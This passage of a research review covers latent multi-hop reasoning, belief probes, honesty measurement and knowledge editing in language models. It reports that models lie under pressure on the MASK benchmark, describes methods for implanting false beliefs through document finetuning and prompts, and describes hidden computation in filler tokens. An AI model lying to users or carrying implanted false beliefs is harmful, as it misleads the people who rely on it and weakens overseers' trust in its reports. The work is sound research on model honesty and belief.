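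The score means little by itself, so the researchers checked whether it was higher for the real prompt than for an altered one. They changed either the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second comparison is stricter, because a model that only associated the word "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder would pass the first but would not be expected to score higher with "singer" than with "plagiarist".

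A higher score still doesn't show that the model uses the name for anything. For the second hop, the researchers therefore compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $\mathbf{p}_2$ and $\mathbf{p}_1$ are the probabilities it gives to each possible next token in the two cases, their consistency score is

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(\mathbf{p}_2,\mathbf{p}_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(\mathbf{p}_1,\mathbf{p}_2), \qquad H(Q,P) = -\sum_i P_i \log Q_i$$

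A higher score means more similar predictions. (This is a different measure from the consistency of BeliefBank and REFLEX.) It works even when the model is wrong about the mother, since a model that takes both hops should then be wrong in the same way on both prompts. But the predictions could also be similar just because both prompts ask for somebody's mother. So the researchers changed the network's internal state slightly, in the direction that raises recall of Stevie Wonder fastest:

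$$\mathbf{x}^l \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{x}^l + \alpha\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is that direction (the gradient of the entity recall score) and α sets the size of the change. The researchers calculated whether the consistency score starts to rise as α increases from zero. If it does, stronger recall of the singer is pushing the model towards what it predicts for the singer's mother. The test gives causal evidence of whether stronger recall raises consistency, but it counts a tiny effect the same as a large one, so it can't show how much the model's actual answer depends on this route.

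| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that, as models get larger, their ability to recall single facts improves faster than their ability to combine them.

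The 7B model passed both tests on 46% of prompts when the song changed and on 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. These figures are close to what the separate results would produce if the two tests were unrelated. For example, unrelated tests with pass rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The comparison is rough because the best layers differ, but it suggests that the combined figures add little evidence of a connected two-step process beyond the separate results.

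Results also varied widely by type of question. The 70B model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. The researchers chose that threshold because it is 80% squared, and the "more than 80%" in the paper's abstract appears to be the threshold for each hop separately. For one type, about national anthems, the 13B model passed both tests on 82% of prompts. The true rates may be higher, since the method follows only one possible route through one layer at a time and uses only the first token of a name.

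### Shortcuts and SOCRATES

TwoHopFact did not test whether models answer correctly. Correct answers are hard to interpret, as they were in the cloze tests, because a model can give one without combining the facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then find that year's host. But it could also answer "United States" because the name often occurs with hers, much as Chicago does with Obama's, or because the United States is a good guess for many such questions.

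In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to rule out shortcuts. They excluded questions where the first item and the answer might have appeared together in training text, chose the relations carefully, and removed cases that a model could guess or solve by matching part of a name. They then measured latent composability, which is how often a model that knows both single facts answers the two-hop question correctly without writing out any steps.

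The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country and only 5% when it was a year. The measure covers only questions where the model knows both facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the 5%. Models did far better overall when they could write out their reasoning. The researchers also found a representation of the bridge entity inside the network more often for the kinds of question with high composability, as one would expect if models were using it to reach the answer.

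How well the filter works is uncertain. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out that filtering documents on the scale of a training corpus is notoriously hard. They avoided the problem by finetuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of these pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?) with its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243 pairs, it included only the individual facts.

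The models learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a network works through its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if the first is stored in a later layer. The researchers trained Llama to store the first facts in earlier layers and the second facts in later ones, but this didn't help. If storage order were the only obstacle, accuracy should have been around 50% even without this training, because about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Training the network to represent the bridge entity, which links the two facts, partway through its layers didn't help either.

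Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The first result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing. The most convincing success came when Llama had to combine an invented fact with a real one. It learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name that language's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, and no text could have linked the fictional person to the answer. Llama knew only about 65% of the real facts, so the 20% figure understates how often it could combine facts it knew.

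Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models are definitely capable of latent two-hop reasoning. They speculate that it often fails because a network learns one representation of "Hay" as the answer to one question and another as the subject of a different question, and the two may not match. They can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. The cause may be the same as in the 2020 experiment, though nobody has tested this. There, BERT also failed to compose isolated facts but succeeded when the names appeared in richer contexts.

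### What written steps add

Written reasoning avoids the mismatch, because once the model has written "Stevie Wonder" it can read the name back as input. The answer then depends on what the model has written, including any mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), with Kassner as an adviser, measured this dependence in a study of unhelpful thoughts in models that write long reasoning before they answer.

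The researchers used 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and four kinds of unhelpful passage: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the question itself. Asked to judge the passages, the larger models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but all the models struggled to spot wrong solutions. When the researchers placed the passages at the start of a model's own reasoning, every kind reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

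The smallest of the main models (7 billion parameters) scored 1.3 times as high as the largest (70 billion) when given only the first tenth of an unrelated passage. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. In 28 of 30 failures that the researchers read, the 70B model continued in the style of the unrelated passage. It re-examined its reasoning in 29 of the 30, but only checked details within the wrong problem.

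Instructing the models to look out for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy in these cases. The results show that written reasoning can determine a model's answer, and that recognising a bad argument is a different skill from abandoning one. They don't measure how often models go wrong unprompted, because the researchers wrote or selected the passages.

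Written reasoning also helps models answer simple factual questions that don't seem to require intermediate steps, such as the year in which someone entered a hall of fame. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) report experiments at Google that compared Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. They checked whether the right answer appeared in any of up to 100 attempts. With reasoning on, the models found answers that they almost never produced with it off.

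Two further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash separately tested possible reasons why reasoning improves recall. In one, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This improved recall substantially, apparently because the extra text gives the network more computation before it answers, but it never worked as well as real reasoning. In the other, they kept only the facts the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any mention of the answer. A short list of these facts recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model was better at naming the tenth king of Nepal after listing the first nine. BeliefBank's feedback may have worked in a similar way, since it also placed a model's earlier answers before a new question.

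Models reached the right answer significantly less often when their reasoning contained even one invented fact. Hard questions could explain part of this, since they would produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. But accuracy improved when the researchers kept only attempts whose facts they could verify, so invented facts are at least a useful warning sign of a wrong answer.

### Recent models without written steps

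In March 2026, Kassner's page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, listed no papers from that year. Other researchers have made more recent measurements, which show a clear improvement.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Greenblatt chose combinations of facts that are unlikely to appear together in text, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

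| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the help of filler, which is text without content placed between the question and the answer (here, the numbers from 1 to 300). Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two facts and 18% on three. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so any response that included reasoning counted as wrong. Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without showing it in the response, so there is a small chance that its scores are too high. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%.

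In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out steps, and proposed two test questions. One was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. Newer models have since appeared, so the table probably understates what the best models can now do.

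Smaller models are still weak at combining facts internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch and asked for a birth year they could only find through another person. They answered one-step questions almost perfectly, but most did little better than guessing on two-step ones. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added to the task. This fits Greenblatt's results if latent reasoning emerges late, as parameters and training increase. It also makes the flat second-hop result for LLaMA-2 look less like a permanent limit, though Gemini and GPT-4 differ in much more than size.

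In *Omanic* (2026), models answered only about 60% of multi-step questions correctly without written reasoning, even when they had correctly answered all the single-step questions that made up each one.

### Finding the route to an answer

A model can reach a correct two-hop answer by recalling a stored sentence, relying on an association, guessing or combining the two facts, and the answer looks the same in each case. SOCRATES and the invented facts help rule out the explanations other than combining facts, but they don't show how the network does it. The usual account, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later ones use it, may be too simple. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models follow this order.

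Written steps are also an incomplete guide to how a model reaches its answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) argues that they often justify the answer after the fact rather than drive it. With the unhelpful passages, however, changing the text did change the answers. The "Let me think" experiment shows that a model can also benefit from text that contains no reasoning.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, during such text. Adding a hundred or more filler tokens, such as dots, raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions like Mozart's age at death plus 93. To find the hidden steps, the researchers turned the network's internal state at each dot into probabilities for words and numbers, essentially the same technique as the entity recall score. A second language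 model then picked the likely intermediate values from the top candidates. This method recovered 82% to 94% of the values across four kinds of task, without the researchers telling the system what to look for.

When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers incorrectly, both numbers were usually still visible at the dots, but the sum was missing. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which resembles the weak second hop in LLaMA-2. To test whether the model uses these hidden values, the researchers transplanted the internal state at the dots from one question into another that differed only in the fact to recall. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore carried part of the calculation, though usually not enough to determine the answer alone. The tasks had known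 intermediate values that fit in a word or a number, and decoded steps would be harder to check in reasoning without such agreed stages.

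## What the findings mean for belief, honesty and knowledge editing

### When an answer counts as a belief

Kassner cautions against taking the word "belief" too literally. Under her working definition, a model believes a statement if it generates the statement or answers "yes" to it. This is a simple version of a broader account, for which she cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that an agent believes a statement if it acts as if the statement were true. She notes that other versions are possible.

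Answering a question is only one way to act on a belief. Someone who believes it is raining will say so when asked, but will also take an umbrella. A model, however, can act on a claim in one task and reject it in another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model then used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so either test alone would have given a clear but misleading result.

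Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. Economists can use bets to find out what people believe, but a model can't receive winnings and may have no preference for them. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four criteria for treating it as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

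| Criterion | What it requires of the representation | Closest tests in Kassner's work |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on topics where the model should know the answer | Cloze questions |
| Coherence | It respects logic and does not change when a sentence is reworded | Negation, ParaRel, BeliefBank, REFLEX |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects | None |
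| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Strengthening the bridge entity in two-hop questions |

Her tests mainly provide evidence about coherence. That evidence is indirect because most of the tests score answers, while the criteria apply to what is inside the network. A model might have a coherent representation but fail to use it when answering. Conversely, BeliefBank reached 97% consistency by combining the model with a solver, so the result is little evidence of coherence in the model alone. The two-hop experiment did intervene inside the network, but on the representation of a person, not on a representation of whether a statement is true.

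In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use their internal representations to answer questions. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions that came with a false suggestion, for example that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York. While the models reasoned, the researchers measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from the internal states. The name that was dominant in those states predicted the final answer, and strengthening a chosen name steered the models to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. But the researchers count any concept that emerges in the network as a belief, so a model can "believe" Paris and New York at the same time. Their result shows that internal representations guide the answer, but not that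 the model takes one of them to be true.

### Searching the network for knowledge

None of the four criteria is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined a probe, a small program trained to read a model's beliefs from its internal states. It scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once they added negated sentences. BERT's answers had shown a similar weakness with negation.

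Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made consistency under negation the basis of their probe. They wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false, and without needing people to supply the right answers. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the network's internal state for each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" state and the average "No" state, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe turns what remains into a probability that the statement is true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two statements, training minimises the average of

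$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term stops the probe from meeting this condition by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which amount to accepting a contradiction, produce 1.13.

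Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions into the prompt, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, but the probe's accuracy did not drop. The network evidently still held information that its answers no longer reflected. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

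In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this test does not single out knowledge. A probe could respond to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by giving $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero even though the probe doesn't track truth.

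The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. In one, where the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in a substantial number of the 50 training runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another, the prompts included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probe learned to predict her opinion instead of judging the review.

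With an instruction-trained model, the Alice result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. But it matters more for the method's purpose than the random-word result. Random words are an artificial distraction, whereas a model may represent what some person thinks as consistently as what is true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty telling the two apart. As with ParaRel and BeliefBank, consistency alone doesn't show that the answers are right or that they are beliefs.

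A probe trained on labelled answers avoids part of this problem, because the labels tell it what to look for. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to ask whether models know facts that they do not express. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

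Answers can be scored externally, using the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs, or internally, using its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often than every external score does. In one example, Gemma 2 was tested on who makes the Volvo B58 bus, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Its probabilities of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its judgements of whether each answer was true ranked five, and a probe of its hidden states ranked all eight.

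The researchers tested the models on 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled about 1,000 answers to each. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, and a smaller test of Qwen3 32B found a gap of 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts.

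A trained probe might learn facts from its training data, but Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions. The result therefore supports the old argument that a model's answers give only a lower bound on what it knows. It is less clear whether hidden knowledge is also belief. Kassner's definition excludes a fact that the model never generates and does not confirm when asked. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use would also count against calling hidden knowledge belief if the information has no effect on what the model does. Gekhman and colleagues did not check whether the models knew related facts, but they mention this as an extension and cite BeliefBank for it.

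### Truth, consistency and honesty

A statement is true if it matches the world. Answers are consistent if they don't contradict each other, and a model is honest if it states what it believes. Suppose a model believes, and always answers, that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that the national parliament sits there. Its answers are consistent and honest, but false. If the model then follows an instruction to mislead the user and says "Canberra", its statement is true but dishonest. Llama 2's answers about the albatross contradicted each other, but neither was a lie if the model had no settled belief to hide.

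In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance when drafting a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the fact three times neutrally. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral answers disagree, the benchmark records "no belief" and does not count a lie.

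Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure, its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

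Kassner's results on consistency matter for tests of this kind, although her papers don't study honesty. If a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, a different answer under pressure may be another effect of wording rather than a lie. Setting aside the unstable cases as "no belief" deals with this but introduces a bias. The honesty score is the share of all examples without a lie, so these cases raise it, and a model with erratic answers can appear more honest than one with firm beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which may explain part of their lower honesty scores.

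Passing the checks doesn't prove that a belief is firm. Xu and colleagues found that misleading context overturned most of Qwen3's stable answers. Pressure could similarly change what a model believes, in which case a false answer would be a mistake rather than a lie. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding prompts that present supposed new evidence, and GPT-4o's later admissions suggest that most of its lies did contradict its beliefs.

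### Why edits often fail to spread

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a different answer about a chosen fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a widely used editing benchmark from 2022, from ParaRel's facts and templates. CounterFact tests whether an edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is paraphrased, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. An edit can do well on all three tests without updating the model's answers about other facts that depend on the edited one.

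Suppose an edit makes a model name Michael Jackson, instead of Stevie Wonder, as the singer of "Superstition". When asked for the mother of the song's singer, the model should now name Jackson's mother, Katherine. It will do so if it first identifies the singer and then recalls the singer's mother. If it has stored the mother as a separate fact about the song, it will still answer "Lula", the name of Wonder's mother. Yang, Kassner and their co-authors made this point in their 2024 paper on two-hop questions. They found that the evidence of this two-step inference varied greatly between types of question, so an edit probably changes related answers more reliably for some types than for others.

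Even a model that infers the answer may not apply an edit to the facts that depend on it. Balesni and colleagues suggested that networks represent a name differently when it is an answer than when it is the subject of a new question. If so, editing one representation might not affect the other. It is also sometimes unclear what should follow from an edit. Slocum and colleagues point out that if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might preserve it.

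In her thesis, Kassner calls editing "not a very practical solution" for keeping models up to date. She thinks giving the model current text to consult is more practical. In 2020, she and Schütze built a system of this kind, BERT-kNN, which finds Wikipedia passages similar to the question and combines them with BERT's prediction. It beat BERT by about 10 points on cloze questions and could supply facts missing from BERT's training text.

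The REFLEX paper presented editing more favorably, as a possible way to write repaired answers back into the network. The two remarks concern different tasks. Consulting a document can supply a missing fact, but it doesn't remove the contradictions in the network. REFLEX's repairs made the answers more consistent but not noticeably more accurate, so writing them back would make some wrong answers permanent.

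### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways to implant a false belief in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected parts of the network to replace one answer with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

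The 24 false claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others concerned conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf. The claims also included technical errors, some subtle (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and some blatant (the inverse cube law).

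| Method | Using the claim in related tasks | Keeping it when challenged | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly succeeded, except with blatant errors | Often failed | Resembled a true statement on a standard probe, but not on a stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly failed | Failed | Performed poorly |
| Document training | Mostly succeeded, except with blatant errors | Mostly succeeded, less often with blatant errors | Resembled a true statement on a standard probe; the stricter one missed only the most plausible claims |

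After document training taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used that temperature when programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Telling the trained models that they had just learned something false and should rely on common sense weakened the implanted beliefs only slightly. The beliefs also mostly survived four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken them in Qwen3 32B, though the test stopped at 1,200 tokens.

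One kind of evidence isn't enough, because a standard probe classified the implanted claims as true in the prompted models, yet those models often abandoned the claims when challenged. The stricter probe was trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, but detecting a difference between them does not prove that a model disbelieves the falsehoods. This probe partly responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. It missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

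AlphaEdit's failure supports Kassner's doubts about small, targeted changes, although the comparison was uneven. AlphaEdit received single-sentence claims, while the documents came from a detailed account of a world in which the claim was true, including its implications. Document training may have worked better because it can teach many of the dependent facts directly, leaving fewer for the model to infer. The result also suggests that further training, the other route the REFLEX paper mentioned, is the more promising way to write repairs back to the model. But tens of thousands of documents per claim would be a lot to generate and train on when correcting a graph with hundreds of statements.

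Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false claims without a separate training run for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. They could then put a new fact in the same place in a prompt. With 10,000 training facts, the rate at which the model appeared to believe facts it had not seen in training rose from 0.09 to 0.86 on simple questions. When challenged, the model dropped these beliefs more easily than those from separate document training.

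The model also sometimes mentioned that the prompt had supplied the fact, which Sutradhar and Roger counted as a failure to believe it. They made this less frequent by rewarding the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, but warned that training against a test of belief makes the test harder to trust. They also decoded the model's internal states to check for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared no more often than when the model recalled true facts.

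Their warning also applies to consistency. A model's high consistency score is weaker evidence of belief if BeliefBank's solver corrected its answers, or if Calanzone and colleagues' method trained it to be consistent, than if it reached the same score without such correction or training.
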